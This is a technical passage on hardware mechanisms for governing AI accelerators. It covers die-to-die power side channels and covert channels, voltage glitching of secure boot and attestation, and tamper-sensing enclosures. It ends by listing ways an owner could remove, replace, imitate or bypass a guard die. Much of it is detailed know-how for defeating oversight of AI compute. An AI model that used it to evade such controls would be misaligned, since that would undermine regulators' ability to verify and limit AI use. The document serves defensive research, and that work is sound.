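A monitor in the interposer can block a forbidden request, but dies can also affect each other without sending requests, because they share power wiring. When one die draws more current, its neighbours' supply voltage dips. A malicious die can measure these dips to detect what a neighbour is doing, and an owner can cause them from outside to make a security check fail.

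### How one die feels another's current

Supply wiring has a small resistance R and a small inductance L. If a die's current rises by ΔI over a time Δt, the voltage at a neighbour on the same wiring falls by

ΔV = R·ΔI + L·(ΔI/Δt).

The first term lasts as long as the extra current flows, and the second only while the current is changing. Suppose R is 0.2 milliohms, L is 5 picohenries, and the current rises by 10 A in 10 nanoseconds. The resistive drop is 2 mV and the inductive drop is 5 mV, so the neighbour's supply dips by 7 mV and then settles 2 mV below where it started. Designers place capacitors on the dies and in the package to supply sudden bursts of current, which makes the dip smaller and slower.

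Logic gates slow down as the voltage falls, so a die can detect a dip by timing its own circuits. The simplest sensor is a ring oscillator, the same loop of inverters that measures ageing. Feichter (2022) gives gate delay as inversely proportional to voltage, so on a 0.8 V supply a 2 mV drop slows the oscillator by 0.25%, and a counter that normally reaches 1,000 in a microsecond reaches 997 or 998. A faster sensor, the time-to-digital converter, sends a pulse down a chain of gates and records how far it gets in one clock cycle.

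Both sensors consist of ordinary digital logic, so they don't look out of place in a die. Knichel, Moos and Moradi (*The Risk of Outsourcing*, 2020) warn that a circuit block licensed from another company could contain such a sensor.

### Sending data from die to die

In a covert channel, two circuits cooperate to pass data along a path not designed for communication. A trojan in one die could use one to send a key to another die that has a network connection.

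Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer (2019), in *Reading Between the Dies*, built the first such channel between dies on an interposer. They used five VU9P FPGAs, one on a local board and the others in Amazon's and Huawei's clouds. The VU9P is the three-die chip that Deric and colleagues later probed with a laser. Thousands of ring oscillators on one die switched on and off to change the current, and 25 on another die acted as sensors. On an Amazon board, a sensor's count of about 1,065 changed by only a few.

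The researchers encoded each bit as either on then off or off then on. The receiver only had to compare two successive counts, so slow changes in temperature didn't matter. The channel carried 488 kilobits per second on Amazon's boards and 781 on Huawei's, with over 99.9% accuracy. By varying how many oscillators switched on, the researchers reached 4.6 megabits per second on the local board, at 97.6% accuracy. The signal was weaker between the two outer dies than between neighbours, but accuracy stayed above 99.9%. The cloud companies rented each FPGA to only one customer at a time, so the channel didn't put their customers at risk.

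A shared supply can also carry signals between separate boards. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) describes channels from a CPU or GPU to an FPGA on another board, where the boards shared only an external power supply unit. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) explains that the sender alternated between heavy and light work.

### Recovering a key from power measurements

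A side channel needs no cooperation from the victim. Schellenberg, Gnad and colleagues (2018), in *Remote Inter-Chip Power Analysis Side-Channel Attacks at Board-Level*, loaded a voltage sensor into an FPGA and used it to attack another chip on the same board while that chip ran RSA and AES. The chips didn't have to exchange data. Because the sensor arrived as a software update, inspecting the hardware would not have revealed it.

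The method, power analysis, relies on the fact that a circuit's current depends slightly on the data it handles. *Spying Across Chiplets* shows this on a small circuit that XORs an 8-bit input x with an 8-bit secret key k and looks up the result in S, the substitution table from AES. For each possible key k*, the attacker predicts the current from

p(x, k*) = the number of 1s in S(x ⊕ k*).

The attacker records a trace, which is a series of current or voltage readings, for each of many inputs. The correct key is the one whose predicted readings best match the traces. An AES-128 key has 16 bytes, and the attacker can find each one separately, so they must test only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸.

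In the simulation, 256 traces captured by a second chiplet across a 20 µm air gap were enough to recover the victim chiplet's 8-bit key. The second chiplet picked up the signal from the victim's supply line with a metal plate or a 1 mm wire. The researchers left out the capacitors that a real supply would have and simplified the materials and wiring. They caution that their results prove only that some signal leaks.

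Real measurements contain much more noise. If the correlation between prediction and measurement is ρ, an attacker needs very roughly

N ≈ 25/ρ²

traces. A correlation of 0.1 requires 2,500 traces, and 0.001 requires 25 million. *On-Device Power Analysis Across Hardware* reports an attack that took 160 million traces, about 5 gigabytes of data. It used only the microcontroller's own analogue-to-digital converter and worked even from outside the chip's secure area.

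### Power readings, heat and contention

Some GPUs let any user read their power use. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) took power and temperature readings from an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU with a 300 W limit, about seven times a second for two minutes. They used the readings to identify the family of a language model with 95% accuracy and of a vision model with 91%, and to work out the number of layers and attention heads. The readings did not reveal the models' weights. They assumed that the attacker rents one partition of the GPU while the victim uses another. NVIDIA told them that operators should disable this telemetry for confidential computing and partitioned GPUs.

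Heat can carry data between dies that have separate supplies, but slowly. *Thermal-Aware 3D Design for Side-Channel Information Leakage* (2025) cites covert channels of up to 12.5 bits per second, and *Chiplets on Wheels* (2024) reports 2 bits per second between processors emulated on an FPGA.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Shared supply, local FPGA board | 4.6 million | 56 microseconds |
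| Shared supply, Amazon's FPGAs | 488,000 | 0.5 milliseconds |
| Heat, fastest cited | 12.5 | 20 seconds |
| Heat, emulated processors | 2 | 2 minutes |

Even the slowest channel, at 12.5 bits per second, could leak a key in minutes, but it would take about 20 years to leak a gigabyte of model weights.

Contention channels depend on delay instead of voltage or heat. If two programs share a link or a memory unit, heavy use by one slows the other, and the slowed program can detect this by timing its own requests. *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated such a channel between GPUs over NVLink. *PAGE404* (2026) crossed the boundary between partitions of a single GPU, using memory-access counters that the partitions share.

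Williams and colleagues warn that a malicious chiplet could time traffic on a shared network to infer its neighbours' memory accesses. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* considers AI hardware especially exposed because language models move data in highly predictable patterns. A cleaner power supply does not prevent this leakage, which comes from contention for the network. The remedy is to reserve part of the shared resource for each user, which leaves some capacity idle.

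### Making a check give the wrong answer

Voltage changes can also cause errors. Each signal in a digital circuit has to arrive before the next clock tick. A brief dip in voltage slows the signals, so the circuit may store a wrong value or a processor may skip an instruction. If this happens during secure boot, the processor may accept firmware it should have rejected. Engineers call causing these errors on purpose voltage fault injection, or glitching.

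*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes a fault attack on the AMD Secure Processor, the root of trust in AMD's multi-die Epyc server chips. The fault made the processor's permanent boot code accept the researchers' public key, so the processor ran firmware they had signed. The attack worked on all three generations of Epyc that then supported SEV, AMD's system for encrypting virtual machines. The equipment cost about $42, and the researchers prepared one server for the attack in under four hours.

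The altered firmware could decrypt a customer's virtual machine while its attestation report still passed. The researchers also extracted the keys that sign these reports. An attacker could buy one Epyc chip, extract its keys and use them to sign false reports for other machines without physical access to those machines.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from stolen keys by tying the newest kind to the firmware version. For each firmware component, the chip starts with a secret for version 255 and hashes it once for each step down:

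s₍ᵥ₋₁₎ = SHA384(sᵥ).

Firmware at version 7 can therefore compute the secret for version 6 but not for version 8. The researchers obtained the secret at the top of the chain, which gave them valid keys for every version, including future ones. They recommend deriving the key from a hash of the firmware itself, as DICE does. But every update would then change the key, even one unrelated to security, and AMD's support for older versions would stop working.

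AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement. A spokesperson later stressed that the attack requires physical access, Sharma reports in *AMD hardware security tricks can be bypassed with a shock of electricity*. The researchers disagreed that this made the threat unrealistic, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*.

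In August 2023, AMD responded to a related attack on its desktop and laptop processors in *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*. It rated the flaw's severity as high but said physical attacks were outside its threat model, and that this one worked only on individual units and required prolonged access. It suggested that computer makers look into a defence using a separate security controller. AMD also told Tom's Hardware, for *AMD TPM Exploit*, that it was developing hardware protections for future products. AMD announced no fix for the affected Epyc chips in these statements, and an update can't replace their permanent boot code.

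An accelerator's owner has prolonged access to individual units. Because each chip has different keys, a regulator could revoke a stolen identity after noticing it on several machines at once. But the original SEV signing key can't be revoked, so the maker would have to design for revocation in advance.

### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Works against | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
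| Separate supply for each die | Sensing by neighbours | Performance and energy | Heat, and any supply shared further upstream |
| Regulators inside the package | Sensing, and voltage faults from outside | Silicon area and heat | Faults caused by electromagnetic pulses |
| Masking | Power analysis | At least twice the circuitry | An attacker with many more traces |
| Added noise | Power analysis | Power | An attacker with more traces |
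| Glitch detector | Voltage faults | Area and false alarms | Disturbances it doesn't recognise |
| Repeated checks | All kinds of fault | Start-up time | Faults that defeat every check |

Giechaskiel and colleagues conclude that restricting where customers place their circuits can't stop the channel between dies. They suggest independent power supplies, but expect these to carry heavy performance and energy penalties.

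Williams and colleagues report that putting regulators in an active interposer cut the largest resistive drop by 73.7% in a 64-core design. Nobody measured leakage in that design, but if it fell in proportion, an attacker would need about 14 times as many traces, since the number needed varies inversely with the square of the correlation.

Masking splits a secret bit s into two shares, a random bit s₁ and s₂ = s ⊕ s₁. Neither share reveals s alone, so an attacker has to combine the leakage from both. With a noisy sensor, the number of traces then grows with the fourth power of the noise instead of the square. If the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, the factor is 10,000 instead of 100. But multiplying two masked bits takes four multiplications instead of one, plus fresh random bits:

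(a₁ ⊕ a₂)(b₁ ⊕ b₂) = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂.

Masking the encryption of a 10 TB/s link could therefore more than double its estimated power use of 24 to 72 W. A lower-power plan is to mask only the circuits that use long-term keys and to replace session keys before an attacker can collect enough traces to recover them.

Buhren and Krachenfels point to an NVIDIA patent on glitch detection, in which circuits on one supply monitor the voltage on another and raise an alarm. They call the approach promising but warn that it might miss some harmful disturbances. An accelerator's own workload also causes sudden voltage dips, so a sensitive detector could shut down an honest customer's training run.

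Firmware can check a result twice and represent "pass" with a long pattern that a few flipped bits can't produce. If a disturbance defeats one check in a thousand, a second independent check raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs from a thousand to a million.

### Testing for leakage

Designers usually look for leakage with a statistical test before trying to recover a key. They record one group of traces while the chip encrypts the same input repeatedly, and another while it encrypts random inputs, with the same key throughout. At each moment in the trace, they compare the two averages:

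t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is a group's average, s its standard deviation and n its number of traces. By convention, a value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. Chance alone produces such a value about seven times in a million, so long recordings give false alarms, and testers repeat the measurement to see whether the same moment fails again.

The result depends heavily on the number of traces. Suppose the averages differ by 0.01 mV and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 mV. With 10,000 traces in each group, t is about 0.7 and the chip passes, but with a million in each, t is about 7 and it fails.

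A pass therefore means only that one sensor, in one position and under one workload, found no difference in averages with that many traces. A masked design can pass and still leak through the spread of the readings, which takes a separate test to detect. A failure doesn't prove that anyone can extract the key, so the designer has to attempt an attack to find out how many traces extraction takes.

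The designer should measure leakage at each neighbouring die and at the power pins. Some tests should run with the compute dies idle, since an owner can stop their work to reduce noise in the signal. The tests should use more traces than an attacker could collect before the key changes.

### Does this apply to a kilowatt accelerator?

A package that draws 1 kW at 0.8 V carries 1,250 A. With the shared resistance of 0.2 milliohms from the earlier example, the supply voltage would drop by 250 mV and the package wouldn't work, so the resistance has to be much lower. At 20 microohms, the drop would be a tolerable 25 mV.

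Lower resistance also weakens the leak. If an encryption block's current varies by 10 mA, the neighbours' supply voltage changes by 0.2 microvolts. A 1% fluctuation in the compute dies' current changes it by 250 microvolts, which is 1,250 times as much. The correlation would then be about 0.0008, and an attack would need roughly 39 million traces, which a sensor recording 100,000 traces a second would collect in six and a half minutes. The estimate ignores the capacitors, which would make the attack harder. It also assumes the compute dies are busy, but an owner can switch them to idle, which would make the attack easier.

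No published work appears to show supply leakage between the compute dies of a kilowatt accelerator, or a key recovered from a security die beside them. An attacker would need a malicious die or access to the chip's own sensors, because GPU customers can't add circuits the way FPGA customers can, who can build a sensor almost anywhere. Covert channels should carry over more easily, because a compute die can change its current by hundreds of amps and researchers have already used GPUs as senders between boards. Contention channels need less extrapolation, since researchers have demonstrated them on GPUs.

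AMD's Epyc is the closest published case for voltage faults. The large current drawn by the compute dies may not protect a small guard die from these faults, especially if the guard die has its own supply pins. Separate pins reduce what neighbouring dies can sense of the guard die's activity, but they also let the owner disturb the guard die alone. A regulator inside the guard die would make that harder but would not stop electromagnetic pulses.

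## Tamper detection and fingerprints at the level of the package

An owner must first get close to the package to probe a wire, swap a die or disturb a guard die's power supply. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a trace of the intrusion that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure responds automatically during the attack, usually by erasing keys.

### Evidence or response

According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper evidence is enough for a regulator who only wants to verify how someone has used an accelerator. A cheating owner would have to open many packages and hide every trace from inspectors. Tamper evidence does little to enforce a promise about future use, since an owner willing to break the promise openly doesn't mind leaving marks. In that case, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the intruder reaches the circuits that enforce the rule.

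Tamper-evident enclosures are also simpler, as they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest adopting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that an owner could tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

An imperfect inspection can still work if packages are sampled at random, as with dies. If an owner has opened 1% of the packages and the inspector recognises 90% of those, a random sample of 300 has about a 93% chance of exposing at least one opened package.

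A tamper-responsive enclosure has to work on every package, and its false alarms do more harm than those from tamper evidence, which only require the inspector to look again. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every ten years and destroyed its accelerator, an owner of 10,000 accelerators would lose about 1,000 of them a year.

### Conductive meshes

A mesh is a set of thin conducting tracks that wind back and forth over the surface they protect. A circuit inside the enclosure monitors their resistance. If a drill cuts a track, the circuit erases the keys, which it keeps in memory that needs constant power.

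Track spacing sets the smallest hole that a mesh will always detect. If the tracks and the gaps between them are each w wide, any hole 3w across must cut a track. A second layer of tracks over the gaps reduces this to 2w.

In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019), Immler, Obermaier and colleagues examined two commercial security modules with meshes. IBM's 4765 sat in a flexible envelope with four layers of tracks, which were at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer. The layout varied between devices, and an opaque resin covered everything. HP's Atalla module had a single loop of tracks 1 mm wide and ran on ten batteries.

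The battery causes most of the practical problems. The monitor has to run from the day the module leaves the factory, and heat, cold or vibration in transit can set it off, so makers typically send these modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating temperature of only 10 to 35 °C. If the battery runs flat, the keys are lost. An attacker may also be able to defeat a resistance measurement by replacing part of a track with a resistor of the same value.

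### Covers that yield a key

Immler and colleagues removed the battery by deriving the key from the mesh itself. Their cover is a flexible circuit board with 16 transmitting electrodes on one layer and 16 receiving electrodes on another, all made of tracks 0.1 mm wide. Wherever two electrodes overlap they form a tiny capacitor, whose value depends on random variations in manufacturing. The cover is therefore a PUF, and the protected device uses it at each power-up:

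1. A circuit under the cover checks every electrode for breaks and short circuits.
2. It groups the transmitting electrodes into eight pairs and measures how each pair differs in capacitance at each of the 16 receivers. This gives 128 values and cancels most of the variation that affects the whole cover.
3. It assigns each value to one of 40 intervals. Helper data and an error-correcting code turn the result into a key, as with an SRAM PUF.
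4. The key decrypts the device's firmware and secrets.

While the device runs, the electrodes keep monitoring the cover, and the circuit erases the decrypted secrets if it detects an intrusion. The circuit can't react when the power is off, but a large enough hole changes the capacitances, so the device can't rebuild the key.

The researchers measured 115 covers and drilled into several. The table gives the minimum randomness that each attack removed from the key. The last figure is based on their estimate of 3.46 bits per value.

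| Attack | Values changed, out of 128 | Randomness destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole | At least 23 | 80 bits |
| 5 mm hole, tracks rejoined with copper wire | 18 | 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, tracks rejoined | 8 | 28 bits |

An attacker who repairs a small hole has only about 2²⁸, or 270 million, possibilities left to try, which is easy for a computer, but would still need the other measurements from inside the enclosure. For the 5 mm hole, the researchers did the hardest repairs before mounting the cover, which made the task easier. A separate measurement of each electrode's absolute capacitance exposed both repairs. However, that check only raises an alarm, which an attacker could try to disable, unlike the damage to the key.

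Temperature also changes the capacitances. Immler and colleagues tested one board with three covers from −20 to +60 °C, and typically found fewer than three to five values in the wrong interval. That is uncomfortably close to the eight values that a repaired hole changes. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) analyses temperature data from the same project. After each group's average was subtracted, most values at 60 °C differed from their 20 °C levels by up to 700 units, and a few by as much as 1,500. An interval is only 500 units wide. Immler and colleagues had reported shifts of less than 130 units, but for one group of electrodes and after a further correction for temperature.

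A code strong enough to correct the effects of heat may also correct the damage from a drill. Garb and colleagues propose a code that recovers the key at the error rate that noise and temperature cause, but leaves an attacker uncertain of the key at the higher rate that drilling causes. In simulation, it achieved 100 bits of security with a 306-bit secret. They did not try to detect holes much smaller than 0.25 mm this way, and instead rely on a thick casing and resin to keep probes from reaching through such holes.

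### Coatings on a die

A coating applies the same principle to one die. Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues (2006), in *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings*, sprayed chips with a hard, chemically resistant material containing random particles of titanium dioxide and titanium nitride. The particles block light and vary the capacitance from place to place. Small comb-shaped sensors in the die's top metal layer measure it, and a circuit computes

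(Cᵢ − C₀) / (C_ref − C₀),

where Cᵢ is the reading from sensor i, C₀ is the reading with no sensor connected and C_ref comes from a reference sensor. Taking the ratio removes the effects of temperature and supply voltage. Each sensor provides about 6.6 bits, so a 256-bit key needs at least 39 sensors, and more once the designer allows for error correction.

After rebuilding its key, the chip checks it against a signed value from the factory. If the check fails, the chip shuts down permanently. In the researchers' experiments, an invasive attack on a coated chip revealed little information about the key. The coating needs no battery.

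Tamper sensors in a die's metal layers would be hard to use on an accelerator's face-down compute dies. The sensors would face the interposer, and the exposed back would have no metal layer to hold them unless the die receives power from that side. An unprotected back is a practical weakness, since a 2013 attack bypassed on-chip tamper detection by probing from the back.

### Radio inside the enclosure

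Radio waves can monitor a much larger space. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put two antennas in a metal case. One transmits and the other receives, at 500 frequencies from 2 to 9 GHz. The waves bounce off everything inside, so the pattern of strong and weak frequencies depends on the exact arrangement of the contents. The system records a reference pattern H₀ in a trusted place and later compares each new pattern H with it, computing for every frequency

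d = 1 − 2·|H|·|H₀| / (|H|² + |H₀|²).

The value of d is 0 if the signal is unchanged and 0.2 if it falls to half its strength. The system averages d over all the frequencies and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

In an empty box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm deep. Detection is harder in a working server because fans move and parts heat up. The researchers first recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. Over the next ten days, a robot lowered a 1 mm needle 40 mm into the server at 117 positions while the processor load rose and fell. With the threshold set to give no false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108.

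These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. The 117 positions exclude a region that the antennas covered poorly. The researchers also chose the threshold after seeing the data, so ten days without a false alarm is weak evidence about the rate over several years. They tested only metal needles, through holes drilled in advance, and suggest that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect. The system needs a battery, because it has to treat any loss of power as a possible attack.

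Waves of this length also detect little within a quarter wavelength of a metal wall, and a quarter wavelength is 8 mm even at 9 GHz. The space under a package's lid is shallower than that, so this version suits a server or tray better than a single package. At 60 GHz the distance would be about 1.3 mm.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that can also change the radio pattern deliberately, using a circuit board with 64 small reflectors installed in a working desktop computer. Software can switch each reflector between two states. The system stores a reference for each setting it will use, then changes settings unpredictably. An attacker who has copied the enclosure and can inject a false signal still doesn't know which pattern to imitate.

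The researchers also wanted to use less of the radio spectrum, since a band 7 GHz wide may interfere with licensed services. With the full band, they detected a 0.3 mm needle at all 250 positions, again with no false alarms. With a 20 MHz band and one fixed setting of the reflectors, they missed it at 77.2% of the positions. Across 50 random settings, the miss rate ranged from 36% to 70%, so detection depends heavily on the setting.

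| Technique | Intrusion detected | False alarms | Temperature | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's mesh | Holes of about 0.3 mm, judging by track spacing | No rate given; more likely in transit | 10 to 35 °C | Yes |
| PUF cover | 0.3 mm hole | Up to about five wrong values, which the code corrects | −20 to +60 °C | No |
| Coating | Invasive attack on one chip | Corrected as for other PUFs | Compensated by a reference sensor | No |
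| Radio, running server | 1 mm needle, 40 mm deep | None in ten days, by choice of threshold | Processor swings of over 20 °C | Yes |

### Fingerprints for a later inspection

A passive fingerprint requires nothing from the package while it is in use. The factory records some feature that is hard to reproduce, and an inspector measures it again years later. The feature could be one of these:

- The texture of a surface, such as the pattern of particles in a resin or of glitter in a clear seal. A camera is enough to record it.
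- An X-ray or acoustic image of the kind used to inspect bare dies, which can also reveal a disturbed layer of adhesive.
- An electrical response, such as the impedance of a wire. A probe or an added circuit changes it.

An X-ray can help an inspector detect tampering without helping a forger. Immler and colleagues could see a 0.2 mm hole in their cover on an X-ray image despite the copper shield, but they couldn't work out the cover's capacitances from the image.

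A fingerprint authenticates only the part of the package that the factory recorded. If that part is a lid with a unique texture, an owner could lift it off, replace a die and glue the same lid back on. The recorded pattern therefore has to run across the joint between the lid and the substrate, so that opening the package breaks it. The factory's reference copy of the pattern also has to be signed or kept outside the owner's control, or the owner could replace it with a new one.

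As with a PUF, the inspector has to choose how much difference from the reference fingerprint to accept. Years of heating and cooling can warp a package, crack its solder and discolour its resin, so genuine packages will not match their references exactly. Published error rates for large packages appear to be scarce. A manufacturer could measure these rates by fingerprinting a few hundred accelerators when new and again after several years of service, then opening and repairing some to see whether inspectors notice.

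### Fitting an enclosure around an accelerator

According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), adapting secure enclosures to AI chips may require substantial work, particularly to let heat out without weakening the boundary. The difference in temperature across a flat layer is

ΔT = P·d / (k·A),

where P is the heat flowing through it, d its thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. The PUF cover contains about 0.13 mm of plastic and adhesive, for which 0.2 watts per metre per degree is a typical conductivity. If a designer put it between a cooling plate and two 800 mm² dies producing a kilowatt, the dies would run about 400 °C hotter than the plate. Spreading the heat over a larger lid would help, but not nearly enough.

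So the boundary has to conduct heat much better, or go outside the cooling plate. If it goes outside, the coolant has to pass through it, and a pipe a centimetre wide is a far bigger opening than the holes these meshes can detect. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air vents with a metal foam that blocks any straight path, and sensing the foam's shape by radio. A similar barrier might work for liquid, or a sealed loop of coolant inside the enclosure could pass its heat to an outside loop through a heat exchanger at the boundary.

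Power and data also have to cross the enclosure boundary. For a kilowatt package, putting the voltage regulators inside the enclosure and supplying power at 48 V would cut the current crossing the boundary from 1,250 A to about 21 A, which requires far less copper. More data connections cross the boundary of a package than that of a whole tray, and the dies need to encrypt sensitive traffic that leaves the enclosure.

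Smaller enclosures need to be opened for repairs less often. If each accelerator has a 5% chance of needing repair in a year, the chance of having to open an enclosure is 5% for a single accelerator, 19% for a tray of four and 98% for a rack of 72. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, and suggest including spare accelerators so that it can keep working after a few failures. They expect this to be easier where switches connect the accelerators, as in NVIDIA's racks, than in a grid like Google's, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others. Repairs are easiest with radio sensing, because a trusted technician can close the case and record a new reference. Immler and colleagues designed their cover so that nobody, including the owner, can service what is inside.

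| Boundary | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Die | In place early in the supply chain; tampering would probably take an ion beam | Leaves the wiring between dies exposed |
| Package | Protects the memory and the links between dies | Heat and dense wiring must cross it; needs the packager's cooperation |
| Board | Room for regulators and a cooling plate | Has to fit each board design |
| Tray | Standard sizes; suits radio sensing | One breach exposes several accelerators |
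| Rack | Links between its accelerators stay inside | Large surface; frequent repairs |

Boundaries can be nested. A tray enclosure could make it hard to bring an ion beam or laser microscope near a protected die, and the die's own sensors would still work if someone got through the enclosure.

### The flexHEG enclosure

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, and several AI chips may share one. If sensors detect tampering, the hardware erases the secrets on both the AI chip and the guarantee processor, including the private key that signs reports. Permanently disabling the AI chip is optional.

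The choice of tamper response matters a great deal for governance. Erasing keys protects a customer's data and prevents false reports, but an owner who wants unrestricted computing may accept losing the keys if the compute dies still work. A regulator can still learn of the loss. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it.

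One proposal describes three ways to disable a chip. Stored charge could overload its circuits, which would require relatively little redesign and might suit existing accelerators. One-time switches spread throughout the die could permanently change its wiring, but the chip's designer would have to build them in. A small amount of reactive material could destroy critical parts with heat, though this is more experimental. The enclosure would also need a battery and several independent sensors, so that defeating one sensor would not stop the response.

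Speed is also a problem. Petrie and Aarne want active sensors to respond within about a millisecond, and warn that rebuilding a PUF key might take seconds. The PUF cover needs 384 milliseconds for an accurate measurement. The radio prototype took a quarter of a second per reading and averaged ten readings, though its designers had not tried to make it fast.

A PUF enclosure could also disable an accelerator without destroying anything, by encrypting firmware that the chip can't run without. But if every accelerator uses the same firmware, a single leaked copy would defeat the protection on all of them. Petrie and Aarne note that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

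None of the prototypes described here enclosed a running AI accelerator. Petrie and Aarne judge from the public literature that the best existing enclosures, which protect much smaller and cooler devices, are very difficult to defeat, though they think states can likely do it. They find it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost such an attacker, and manufacturers publish little about how the enclosures work.

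## Tying compute dies to the die that guards them

An enclosure keeps most people away from the dies, but an owner who gets past it can try to separate the guard die, which enforces a limit, from the compute dies. Binding defends against this by making the compute dies unable to work without the particular guard die that the packager paired with them.

### What governance mechanisms assume

Most proposals for governing AI chips assume, often without stating it, that nobody can separate the part that checks from the part that computes.

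A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a server in a known place. The chip signs the server's challenge with its private key. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 2 milliseconds means the key is at most 300 km away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that an owner who can read the key could load it onto a chip somewhere else. If the key is in the guard die of a split package, the owner doesn't have to read it. They can leave that die running in the approved country and take the compute dies abroad.

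A usage licence is a signed permit for a set amount of computing. The chip needs a public key to check the licence, a meter to count use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Each licence names one device and has a higher number than the one before, so the owner can't use it twice or on a second chip. Intel already sells similar licences that unlock extra functions on its processors. A licence can't limit work that the meter misses or that runs on circuits the throttle doesn't reach.

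Metering can also be used on its own to record how much work a chip has done. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers these counters the cheapest starting point but also the weakest, because firmware can access them and they exist for debugging.

Workload attestation is a signed statement about which program ran. Anyone relying on it assumes that the signer took part in the computation. The TEE.fail researchers violated this assumption by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer.

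### Five ways to separate them

Suppose a package has one guard die and two compute dies, and the guard sends a signal that lets them run. The owner has five ways to defeat it:

- Removal: the owner cuts out or disconnects the guard, and the compute dies carry on without it.
- Replacement: the owner installs another die that always gives permission.
- Imitation: a circuit on the link produces the guard's messages, either by replaying old ones or by signing new ones with a stolen key.
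- Bypass: the guard stays in place and works correctly, but data and instructions reach the compute dies by a route it doesn't cover.
- Replaced firmware: every die stays where it was, but the compute dies run altered firmware that ignores the guard.

Replaced firmware is the most dangerous attack at scale, because it costs almost nothing to copy and may need no work on the package. Signature checks and rollback protection are the main defences against it. Removing the guard die takes laboratory work on each package, but less than replacing it does, because the owner can destroy the guard in place and doesn't have to attach a new die. To defend against removal, the compute dies have to stop when they receive nothing from the guard, rather than run until they are told to stop.

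The designers of these mechanisms recognise the problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* discusses chips that would verify claims about military systems such as drones, and says it would be very difficult to make sure that nobody can swap the chip out during a conflict.

### What replacing a die involves

*Assembly Challenges and Approaches for 2.5D Chiplet Based System* describes a process in which the packager solders the dies in place, fills the gap beneath them with a resin called underfill, and encases them in moulding compound. Someone replacing a die has to undo these steps around it without loosening its neighbours, clean the contacts, and attach a new die with thousands of connections.

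Underfill is a large part of the difficulty. Silicon expands by about 2.8 parts per million per degree, and the laminate under it by about 17. At the edge of a die 28 mm wide, warming by 80 °C would shift one against the other by

(17 − 2.8) × 10⁻⁶ × 14 mm × 80 ≈ 0.016 mm,

which strains the solder. The underfill takes up that strain. Gaynes, Gelorme and Nah (2016), in *Multi-chip Module With Rework Capability*, an IBM patent application, write that ordinary hardened underfill prevents anyone from removing and replacing a chip. They propose hardening it only about 30% of the way, testing the dies, replacing any bad ones and then finishing the cure. By the time a customer receives the package, the easy period is over.

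Directly bonded dies have a similar window. According to Adeia's *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration*, a packager can lift off a die for up to seven days after first contact if the parts are kept at room temperature, or for a month or more if they are kept at −20 °C. Heating then makes the bond permanent, after which separating the dies damages them. Adeia, which sells the technology, reports yields of 95% to 100% for dies replaced within the window.

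The best measured success rate for replacing soldered dies comes from particle physics. In *Building CMS Pixel Barrel Detectur Modules*, König, Hörmann and colleagues replaced 71 readout chips on detector modules, and 60 of the replacements were good. Each chip had 4,160 pixels to connect. A replacement had either fewer than 12 bad connections or about 1,000, with little in between. *Development of an Indium Bump Bond Process for Silicon Pixel Detectors* describes the tool, which heats the faulty chip and lifts it with a vacuum. Once the module is glued to its base plate, it can no longer be repaired. An accelerator's owner would start from something like that glued state, with a die that has many more connections. If the owner still achieved an 85% success rate, 1,500 of every 10,000 packages would be ruined, which a determined owner might accept.

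*Implementing selective rework for chip stacks and silicon carrier assemblies* (Bartley, Becker and colleagues, 2013) is a patent on a way to make dies easier to replace. It describes a metal layer on the back of a die that melts the die's own solder when current flows through it. The designer of a governed package would want to keep such a feature away from the guard die.

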